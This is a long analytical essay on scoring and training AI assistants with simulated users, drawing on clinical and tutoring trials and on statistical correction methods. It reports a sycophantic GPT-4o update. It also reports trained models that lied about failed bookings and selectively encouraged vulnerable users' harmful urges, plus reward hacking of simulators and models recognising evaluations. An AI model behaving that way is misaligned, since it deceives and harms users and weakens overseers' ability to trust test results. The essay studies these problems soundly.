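The score would still be a surrogate for what the person wanted even if a developer replaced every simulated user with a real customer. A database check or a customer's star rating measures something at the end of the conversation, and the person's goal usually lies beyond that point.

### Four possible endpoints

Developers can score a conversation in at least four ways, which the table orders from the quickest to the one that matters most.

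| Endpoint | A customer exchanging a thermostat | A student learning algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic task check | The database shows the right exchange | The final answer is correct |
| Rating of the conversation | A judge finds the assistant clear and efficient | An expert approves of the explanations |
| The person's own judgement of success | The customer says the task is done | The student says she understands |
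| Later benefit | The new thermostat works at home | She solves similar problems alone a month later |

Only the last row is a target outcome in the medical sense, but a lower row isn't necessarily more accurate than the one above it. A customer may believe that a refund is on its way when the assistant never issued it. Only the database would show that mistake, but it can't show whether he wanted a refund or a replacement.

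The choice of what to score can matter as much as the choice of user. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the medical trial by Bean and colleagues in steps. The models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the full case, 83 percent when given a single message in a participant's own words, and 64 percent in full conversations. The participants' own final answers named one only 34 percent of the time.

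The first 31 points of that drop arise within the conversation, so better simulated patients could in principle reproduce them. The other 30 points arise between what the model wrote and what the person concluded. A developer who scored only the model's messages would miss them, even if the simulated patients typed exactly what real patients would. Raman and colleagues use the term "outcome assumption" for the belief that such a score tracks the real result. They argue that no benchmark can test this assumption without data on what people went on to do. They offer the split as an illustration from one study, and the proportions may differ elsewhere.

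### Where the database and the customers disagreed

τ-bench uses the first endpoint in the table. Zhou and colleagues could compare it with the third, because their participants filled in a survey after each of the 495 conversations. It asked whether the assistant had completed the task, and offered five answers: two kinds of "no", "partially", "yes" and "fully".

Participants' answers had little to do with whether the assistant passed the database check. They judged 70.6 percent of the failed runs to be successes, and 33 percent of the passed runs to be failures or only partial successes. So they were no more likely to report success when the assistant passed the check than when it failed. The association between the check and their verdicts was 0.17, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Participants also rated efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance nearly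 the same for passed and failed runs.

These figures don't show which side was right. Some participants probably settled for a reasonable alternative that the answer key didn't allow, as Rossi might have done with the cheaper keyboard. In other cases the key may have been wrong. But participants could also miss errors, because they saw the customer's instruction and some of the assistant's intermediate steps, but not the database state the program checked for. They also had nothing at stake and would never receive an order that revealed a mistake. Their judgement is closer to the target outcome than the database check is, but it is still a surrogate.

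A developer might ask a language model for this judgement instead. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey for the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as more human-like than people did, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale, or more than half the scale's range. It also scored willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, but it scored task completion 0.15 points lower.

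The study can't show whether GPT-5.1 would score every assistant equally generously. A rater that scores polished prose as natural may well give the most generous scores to the assistant that writes the most of it.

### Requests that the policy forbids

Sometimes a customer wants something the company doesn't allow, such as a refund on a ticket that doesn't qualify. The assistant should then refuse and leave the database unchanged, which passes the check even though the customer doesn't get what he wanted. In the survey, participants could answer "no" and give as the reason a policy issue that the assistant had clearly explained. Of the conversations with this answer, 81 percent had passed.

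The answer also combines two questions, whether a rule prevented the task and whether the assistant explained the rule well. A participant who got a correct but curt refusal had no suitable option and may have chosen "task failed".

A single success rate can hide how an assistant treats such requests. Suppose 100 customers contact a shop, 80 with requests its policy permits and 20 with requests it forbids.

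| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted requests completed | 60 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Forbidden requests refused | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Pass rate on the database check | 80% | 68% |
| Customers who got what they asked for | 60% | 80% |

The shop would choose A, while the customers would choose B. Neither total shows that B handles permitted requests slightly better but mostly ignores the rules, so developers should report the first two rows separately.

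Whose judgement should count depends on whom the rule protects. A pharmacy's limit on sales of painkillers protects the customer, who would probably endorse it if he knew the reason. An assistant that enforces the limit serves him, even if he gives the assistant one star. A 30-day limit on returns mainly protects the shop. The shop is entitled to enforce it, but refusing a late return doesn't advance the customer's goal, and a developer shouldn't count the refusal as evidence that the assistant served the customer.

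The assistant can still help such a customer within the rules, for example by telling him right away that the deadline has passed and offering store credit if the shop allows it. A fair test of the assistant would compare the customer's result with the best one the policy permits, but judging whether the service as a whole is good for customers would mean comparing that result with what he needed.

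### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

The largest gap between a good rating and a known benefit comes from a trial with real users and real patients. Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The model read what the officer entered in the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with suggestions. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

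Six family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the AI phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

| Outcome | Odds ratio with AI (95% interval) |
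|---|---|
| Physicians rate the diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Physicians rate the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Patient reports high satisfaction | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Treatment fails within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

A developer using the physicians' ratings as the endpoint would have announced a clear success, but would have found no difference in patient satisfaction, which is unsurprising because patients never saw the tool. For treatment failure, an odds ratio below 1 favours the AI, but the interval includes 1.

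In the raw counts, treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group, for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) compared with 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) in the control group. The odds ratio of 0.77 comes from a model that adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another contributed 401 control patients and 1,088 AI patients. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the AI group was large, the raw comparison is unfair to the AI. The adjusted estimate still warrants some caution because the adjustment reversed the direction of the result.

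The AI may still help, since the interval is compatible with anything from a 45 percent fall in the odds of failure to an 8 percent rise. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a lot to expect from advice that officers were free to ignore. Using the standard formula and their allowance for clustering, a trial would need about 52,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.6 percent.

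A small benefit could still be worth having. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The model cost four cents per patient, so if the estimate is right, each avoided failure cost about $8 in model fees. The trial followed patients for only 14 days, which is too short for most benefits of treating a condition like high blood pressure better to appear.

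The trial also doesn't show that better notes lead to better health. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had shown a red signal. They judged about 92 percent of its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5 percent of the cases and ignored it in 23.2 percent. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, although that comparison was imprecise.

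Raman and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues. Health workers preferred the notes written with a model's help. The model also led them to reconsider which tests to order, but it did not make them better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

### Ratings of tutors and what students learned

Tutoring is convenient for comparing endpoints because researchers can measure learning within hours by testing students without the tutor. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 students on questions in the style of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Students took a maths or verbal test, spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test on their own. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos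 did (95 percent interval 4.1 to 8.2). On average, the AI tutors did as well as the human tutors, within the margin the researchers had set for equivalence.

In a second study, 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written them. Their preferences clearly distinguished most of the models. But some models they rated poorly produced learning gains about as large as human tutors did.

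Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed is part of the reason. The AI tutors took between 1.9 and 31 seconds to reply. In maths, students who got faster replies wrote more messages, solved more practice problems and learned more, though this finding was exploratory and did not hold for the verbal test. The wait doesn't affect a simulated student or an expert who reads a lesson plan.

The ratings may also be better than this comparison suggests. Students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and each AI tutor taught roughly 165 sessions, so two equally good tutors could differ by 3.5 points through chance. That is more than half the effect of AI tutoring. The experts may have picked up real differences in teaching that the tests were too noisy to confirm.

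In *SimulatorArena*, the tutor whose students solved the most problems got the second-lowest rating from them. Solving problems with help is also a poor measure of learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports on a course in mathematical proof that gave 75 students an AI helper earlier than 78 others. The students who got it earlier scored 2.6 points higher on homework (interval 0.2 to 4.9). They scored 2.5 points lower on an exam without AI, though that difference could be due to chance (interval from 5.6 lower to 0.7 higher).

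*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that only guided students avoided this harm.

A score can also understate how much an assistant helped. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided knowledge test, and the gain was still there a week later. Essay quality changed little, so a developer who graded only essays would have missed the benefit.

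### Tutors in ordinary classrooms

Trials in schools and universities come closer to measuring later benefit, and those published in 2026 found effects of very different sizes. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial of the company's own tutor with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked with the tutor in pairs. An outside firm wrote and scored the maths tests. Pupils who used the tutor gained 0.26 standard deviations more than those in ordinary lessons (interval 0.03 to 0.49).

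Teachers also reported that pupils rushed to class, and Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave solutions in only 2 percent. But pupils benefited unevenly. The gain was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation of maths skill a pupil had at the start, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

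Oreopoulos and Low followed remedial maths classes in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some grades practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while others had their usual remedial lessons. The programme raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as researchers would expect from the same website without AI.

Almost all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. A rating of tutoring conversations leaves out students who don't start one, and simulated students always start one. If a tutor raises achievement by 0.3 standard deviations among students who use it seriously, but only one in six does and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.05 standard deviations.

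*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports learning gains in a study of 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes, where instructors designed AI tools for their own courses.

These trials differ in the students' age, the subject, the tool and the lessons it replaced, so we can't attribute their different results to any one factor. A transcript of a good tutoring session would not reveal most of these factors. The same tool may help students whose teacher builds a lesson around it and harm students who use it to finish their homework.

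Students' ratings can also differ from their results. *Does AI Change How Students Learn* describes a semester-long experiment in which students with AI rated the instructor's preparation and use of class time more highly than students without it, but got no better grades. They also spent less time on the course outside class. The AI helped students who wanted the same grade for less work, but there is no sign that it helped those who wanted to master the subject.

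### An update that users liked

Even approval from real users pursuing their own goals can mislead. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The company said that the new version was sycophantic and that, besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

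OpenAI explained that it had added a signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

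More realistic simulated users would not have prevented this, because the people in the trial were real and their approval was genuine. The problem was that they gave it before they could see how the advice turned out. A user who is furious with his employer may like an answer that encourages him to resign on the spot, and may see it differently after a month without a salary. Developers could ask some users a week or a month later whether they acted on the advice and whether they are glad they did. That would bring the third endpoint closer to the fourth, but the test would take longer and many users would not reply.

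OpenAI's update shows that a company can train a model on approval from real users and get one that it considers bad for them. A developer who trains on approval from simulated users runs the same risk, and simulated users may be easier to please than real ones. OpenAI didn't publish any measurements of how the update affected users, so we don't know how much harm it did.

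## When the assistant adapts to the simulated user

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants. Training then optimizes for the simulated score, so a simulator that correctly ranked assistants that weren't trained with it can give a misleading score to one that was.

### Selection for the score

Suppose that an assistant's simulated score *S* is its success rate with real people, *U*, plus an amount *V* that it gains only with the simulator:

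$$S = U + V$$

*V* might come from a habit of closing each message with a confident summary, which simulated customers always accept. A developer makes 100 versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. If *U* and *V* vary independently between versions, with standard deviations of 4 and 2 points, the winner's score will be about 11.2 points above average. *U* accounts for 4²/(4² + 2²), or 80 percent, of that gain, so the winner is about 9 points better than average with people.

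Ordinary assistants may differ little in *V* because they were never rewarded for it. Training an assistant with the simulated user does reward *V*, so it can produce versions that differ widely in it.

| The 100 versions | Correlation of *S* and *U* | Winner's gain in simulated score | Winner's gain with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* varies little (standard deviation 2) | 0.89 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| *V* varies a lot (standard deviation 8) | 0.45 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
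| *V* varies a lot and tends to be high where *U* is low (correlation −0.625) | −0.16 | 15.9 | −1.6 |

The simulated gain in the second row is twice as large as in the first, but the real gain is half as large. The third row describes tricks that raise the simulated score but harm real people, such as agreeing with a customer who is wrong about the return deadline. In that case, a developer who had validated the simulator on the assistants in the first row would encounter the surrogate paradox.

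Picking the best of 100 is also mild compared with reinforcement learning. A single training run can include 100,000 simulated conversations, and after each batch the algorithm shifts the assistant towards whatever scored well.

### Blood sugar in the ACCORD trial

Doctors do something similar when they treat to a target, adding and adjusting drugs until a measurement reaches a set value. In type 2 diabetes the measurement is usually HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Patients with a higher HbA1c have more heart disease, so it seemed reasonable to lower it to the level found in people without diabetes.

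The ACCORD trial tested this in 10,251 North American patients with a mean age of 62, who had had diabetes for about ten years. According to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*, 35 percent had already had a cardiovascular event. Investigators randomly assigned patients to an HbA1c target below 6 percent or to one between 7.0 and 7.9 percent. Doctors used at least two glucose-lowering drugs for patients with the lower target. According to *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, doctors reduced treatment for patients with the higher target if their HbA1c stayed below 7 percent.

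In 2008, the investigators stopped the intensive treatment after about three and a half years, two years early. By then 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the other, or roughly one extra death per hundred patients. *Glycemic control, HbA1c variability, and major cardiovascular adverse outcomes* reports that intensive treatment had not reduced cardiovascular events either. The surrogate, HbA1c, had improved, falling to 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the other.

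Two other trials of intensive treatment make the result harder to explain. The figures come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, and where two are given, the first is for the intensive group.

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Median HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| Median HbA1c at the end | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
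| Severe hypoglycaemia | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 21.1% and 9.9% |
| Deaths from any cause | 22% higher | 7% lower (not significant) | 6.5% higher (not significant) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 35% higher | 12% lower (not significant) | 25% higher (not significant) |

The first suspected cause was hypoglycaemia, blood sugar so low that it can cause confusion, collapse or a disturbed heart rhythm. It was three times as common in ACCORD's intensive group and much rarer in ADVANCE, where deaths did not rise. But VADT had even more of it without a significant rise in deaths, although that trial was too small to rule one out. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that later analyses of ACCORD linked death to other factors, including nerve damage and a starting HbA1c above 8.5 percent.

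Weight gain is another candidate. *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications* notes that more patients in the intensive group gained over 10 kilograms. It also reports that intensive treatment prevented cardiovascular events more effectively in patients who had no heart disease at the start or whose HbA1c was below 8 percent. One reanalysis, which adjusted for patients who switched treatments, concludes that intensive treatment was protective. That adjustment depends on assumptions about why patients switched, whereas the original comparison depends only on random assignment.

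The same HbA1c of 6.4 percent came with different outcomes in the two trials. ADVANCE's patients reached it from 7.2 percent without extra deaths, but deaths rose among ACCORD's patients, who started at 8.1 percent. The patients also differed in other ways, so how they reached 6.4 percent may not fully explain the difference in deaths. But a doctor who keeps adding drugs until HbA1c reaches a target will use whatever lowers it, including measures that don't help the patient.

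### Assistants trained with different simulators

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on assistants. The researchers trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning and varied only the simulated user. Each training conversation had up to five turns. Two language models that could see what the user was supposed to want then rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and their average rating was the reward.

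All four simulators were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was a standard model prompted to play a user. A second role-player began with a real person's first message, and a third also received a personality, such as impatience. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on what people had written in about 269,000 logged chatbot conversations.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of fiction. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. The study compared the untrained assistant, the one trained with the plain role-player and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

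| | Untrained assistant | Trained with the plain role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the plain role-player (0 to 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Score with a second fine-tuned simulator, based on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| WildBench requirements met | 51.1% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
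| People's preference over the untrained assistant (95% interval) | – | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |

Training with the plain role-player raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked its replies no better than before. The other trained assistant's score with the same role-player rose by almost exactly as much, and people preferred it to the untrained assistant and also to the first trained assistant (57.3 percent, interval 53.4 to 61.1). The score with this role-player therefore did not predict which trained assistant people would prefer. No calibration function, which maps a simulated score to a predicted human result, could have corrected this using that score alone, because the two assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 and would have received nearly the same prediction.

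The fine-tuned simulators did rank the better assistant first, but they also scored the assistant trained with the role-player 12 points above the untrained one, an improvement that people did not notice. Some of that gain may come from the judges, since it appeared even with simulators the assistant had not trained with. The two models that produced all the simulated scores had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned what those models score highly as well as what users like.

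WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real chatbot users, has the advantage of using different judges. The assistant writes the next reply in a logged conversation, and three different language models check it against a list of about 11 requirements. Training with any of the three role-players produced a better assistant than no training, and the more realistic role-players helped more. The assistant met 53.6 percent of the requirements after training with the plain role-player, 56.6 percent with real first messages added, and 57.7 percent with personalities added as well. Training with the fine-tuned simulator raised this to 61.5 percent.

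Bigger role-players did not help significantly. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the best role-player with a newer model of 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistant won 52.3 percent of comparisons with the old one, which is within the margin of error. But with a fine-tuned simulator of 32 billion parameters, the share of requirements met rose to 64.8 percent. A more capable role-player may write better without behaving more like a person, while a larger model trained on people's messages imitates them more closely.

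On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator had an advantage of 12.9 percentage points over the plain role-player in creative writing, but no measurable advantage in mathematics or coding. The human study used only writing tasks, where the choice of simulator probably matters most. Participants could also steer every conversation towards the replies they liked, so neither assistant had to continue from its own earlier mistakes. The study measured immediate preference, which is a surrogate for whether the blog post turned out well.

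Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies in logged conversations. It met 61.0 percent of WildBench requirements, about as many as the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator. WildBench also tests single replies, so the comparison favours the assistant trained without a simulator, and people did not try that assistant. Still, the benefit may come more from exposure to real people's messages than from simulation.

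A Google study found the same order but much smaller differences. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller assistant, which met 28.8 percent of WildBench requirements before training. This rose to 39.8 percent after training with a prompted simulator and an external judge, and to 40.6 percent with a fine-tuned simulator and the same judge. The best result, 41.4 percent, came from a simulator that had also learned to do the rating itself. With the external judge, fine-tuning the simulator added 0.8 points, compared with 4.9 in the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, where both kinds of simulator also started from real first messages. Naous and colleagues did not test their trained assistants with people.

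Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, studied a setting closer to customer service. They trained one agent with a simulator built from human conversations and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. The first agent did better with all nine simulated users held back for testing. They also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds with 63.6 percent of people on τ-bench but with 82 to 84 percent of simulated users played by leading models. The human figure matches the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2, so it may come from that older assistant, in which case part of the gap would reflect GPT-5.5 being the better agent. Nobody has yet reported how the two trained agents do with people, and the first agent's advantage could reflect a fault that all nine simulators share.

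Suh and colleagues propose such tests with unfamiliar simulators as a cheap check on whether training will carry over to people. In their study, the check would have exposed the weaker assistant, whose lead over the untrained one shrank from 20 points to 12 in these tests. This is only one success, in a study of three assistants. They also warn that an assistant can learn to exploit a fine-tuned simulator. The simulator has learned how people respond to the chatbots in its logs, but as training changes the assistant, conversations drift into situations the logs don't cover. The simulator's replies may then be unrealistic, and training will reward the assistant for taking advantage of them. They suggest simulating only a few turns at a time, starting from real conversations, or collecting new human conversations with the changed assistant and retraining the simulator on them.

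### A case that carried over to people

An earlier project succeeded with a role-playing simulator. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant that asks about a user's intentions before it writes three pages. A training signal that rates each reply by itself discourages this, because a question looks less helpful than a finished draft. So for each possible reply they had GPT-4o-mini play the user for the next few turns, and they rewarded the reply by how the whole conversation went:

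$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{engagement}} - \min(\lambda \times \text{length},\, 1)$$

For document writing, the first term measured how closely the finished text matched an existing article that the simulated user had in mind. A language model supplied the second term. The third penalised the amount of text the user had to read and write, and λ set the size of that penalty.

In simulated document writing, the judge's engagement rating rose from 46 to 92 out of 100. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with the trained assistant, the original Llama model, or the original model prompted to ask more questions. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained assistant than with the original, and people finished 10.4 percent sooner. The share who found the assistant highly engaging rose from 42.6 to 63.8 percent. Real users therefore benefited too, though less than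 the judge's doubled rating might suggest. Some participants complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

Suh and colleagues used the prompt from *CollabLLM* for their plain role-player, and participants in the two studies did similar writing tasks. Yet the assistant trained in *CollabLLM* improved for people, while the one Suh and colleagues trained with the plain role-player did not. The studies used different models for both the assistant and the simulated user, and people rated a single assistant in one study but compared two in the other. The rewards also differed. *CollabLLM* tied part of its reward to a text written by a person and penalized length, so the assistant could not earn the full reward just by impressing a judge. That may be why the training carried over to people, but no experiment has isolated the effect of the reward. Together,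 the studies show that a role-playing simulator can be good enough for training, but that a high score with it does not guarantee that the assistant has improved for people.

### Training on simulated approval

If approval is the only reward, training can produce behaviour that harms the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

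In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to drink, steal or hurt someone. When the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then had only 2 percent of the users reward it, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users while still giving the others appropriate advice. The same happened when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so any cue that set the group apart seems to have been enough.

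Developers could easily miss behaviour this selective. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change either. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often steered users away from making one. Adding ordinary safety training improved the therapist's scores on the standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful advice.

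These experiments are more than two years old and used small models, and the researchers wrote the simulated users so that harmful replies could earn approval. The results therefore don't show how often this happens in practice, but they do show that models learn to exploit such an opening during training if one exists, even when it is rare. The error can also come from something other than the simulation, because real travellers can't see a failed tool call either.

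### Assistants that recognise a test

An assistant that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in the two, whereas a blood-pressure drug works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. In people, such differences can be large. Practitioners in Bihar who recommended rehydration salts in interviews seldom gave them at work.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that language models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76 to 89 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights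 Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability grows with size across 15 models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separated test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were seeing a test, so their results show how well models can recognise tests when prompted, but not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. Many of the transcripts were also short benchmark questions, which are easier to recognise as tests than a conversation with a simulated customer.

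How easily people can detect a simulated user depends on the simulator. In *TRACER* (2026), people saw one real and one simulated conversation and had to pick the real one. They were right over 98 percent of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing, when a specially trained simulator did. Annotators in *SWE-Together* (2026) couldn't reliably identify simulated users of coding assistants either. An assistant's task is harder in one way, because it sees only one conversation and can't compare it with another. But it may notice patterns that people overlook, and an invented shop can look artificial even if the simulated customer doesn't.

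Recognition matters only if behaviour changes with it. Let *h* be the share of simulated conversations that an assistant treats as tests, *f* the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests, and *d* the difference in its success rate between conversations it treats as tests and all others. The simulated score is then too high by

$$(h - f) \times d$$

Suppose an assistant serves the customer in 90 percent of the conversations it treats as tests and 70 percent of the rest. If it treats 80 percent of simulated conversations and 10 percent of real ones as tests, it succeeds in 86 percent of simulated conversations and 72 percent of real ones. More realistic simulators reduce the share of simulated conversations that the assistant treats as tests. Published measurements mostly cover how often assistants treat simulated and real conversations as tests. For ordinary tasks such as returns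 and bookings, it is unknown how much better an assistant serves the customer when it treats the conversation as a test, and the difference could be zero.

Training with simulated users could increase *d* without any intention to deceive. If simulated customers write long, polite messages and real ones write three words, reinforcement learning strengthens the responses that work for the simulated customers and may leave the assistant's response to short messages unchanged. The chatbot therapist learned to use cues in users' descriptions to treat 2 percent of them differently, and the differences between simulated and real customers are often just as easy to detect.

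## Correcting simulated scores with a human check sample

If people attempt some of the same tasks, a developer can correct a biased simulated score by measuring the bias and subtracting it. This works even if the assistant has learned to exploit its simulator, as long as people talk to that same assistant. Predicting human results for an assistant that people haven't tried is harder, and depends on assumptions that simulated results can't confirm.

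### The difference correction

Suppose simulated users succeed at 78 percent of 1,000 tasks with a new assistant. The developer draws another 100 tasks at random from the same pool and runs each one twice, once with a simulated user and once with a person. On these tasks, simulated users succeed 76 percent of the time and people 62 percent. The simulation is 14 points too optimistic, so the corrected estimate is

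$$78 + (62 - 76) = 64 \text{ percent}$$

This estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is, provided that the 100 tasks are a random sample and the people resemble the assistant's future users. The sample must be random because the error may vary by task. Suppose the simulator overstates the score by 5 points on simple tasks and 25 points on complex ones. If the pool contains equal numbers of both, the average error is 15 points. But if the developer gives people four simple tasks for every complex one, perhaps because simple tasks take less time, the measured error will be only 9 points, and the corrected score will still be 6 points too high.

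The correction also adds noise, because 100 tasks measure the gap imprecisely. With *N* simulated tasks, *n* paired tasks and a correlation of ρ between the paired results, the standard error is given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_T^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_S\sigma_T}{n}$$

where σ<sub>S</sub> and σ<sub>T</sub> are the standard deviations of single simulated and human results, here about 43 and 49 points. If the paired results correlate at 0.7, the standard error is 3.8 points. If they correlate at only 0.3, it is 5.6 points. The 100 human tests by themselves would have given an estimate of 62 percent with a standard error of 4.9 points, so at a correlation of 0.3 the developer ran 1,100 simulated conversations and ended up with a less precise answer.

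That happens because the correction subtracts one noisy result from another. Much of the noise cancels out if the two results tend to rise and fall together, but otherwise it adds up. In this example, the correction helps only if the correlation is above about 0.48. A correlation of 0.7 would also be unusually good. With success rates of 62 and 76 percent, the correlation can't exceed 0.72, and it reaches that only if simulated users succeed at every task that people succeed at.

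### Choosing how much weight to give the simulation

The developer can avoid the loss by applying only part of the correction. Written another way, the estimate starts from the human result and adds the difference between the two simulated results, multiplied by a weight λ:

$$62 + \lambda\,(78 - 76)$$

With a weight of 1, this is the full correction. With a weight of 0, it ignores the simulation. The weight that gives the smallest standard error is

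$$\lambda = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_T/\sigma_S}{1 + n/N}$$

so the simulation counts for less when it is a poor guide to human results on the same task.

| Estimate ± standard error | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tests alone | 62.0 ± 4.9 | 62.0 ± 4.9 |
| Full correction | 64.0 ± 5.6 | 64.0 ± 3.8 |
| Best weight | 62.6 ± 4.7 (λ = 0.31) | 63.4 ± 3.6 (λ = 0.72) |

In machine learning, this method is called prediction-powered inference, a name Angelopoulos and colleagues gave it in 2023. Survey statisticians had long used both the full correction, which they call the "difference estimator", and the weighted one, which is a form of regression estimator. *PPI++* (2023) added the adjustable weight to prediction-powered inference and described the result as "never worse than classical inference", meaning inference from the human data alone.

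Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this guarantee holds only for large human samples. A developer doesn't know the correlation and has to estimate it from the same few human tests, and an error in the weight adds noise of its own. For normally distributed results, the method helps only if the correlation is above

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

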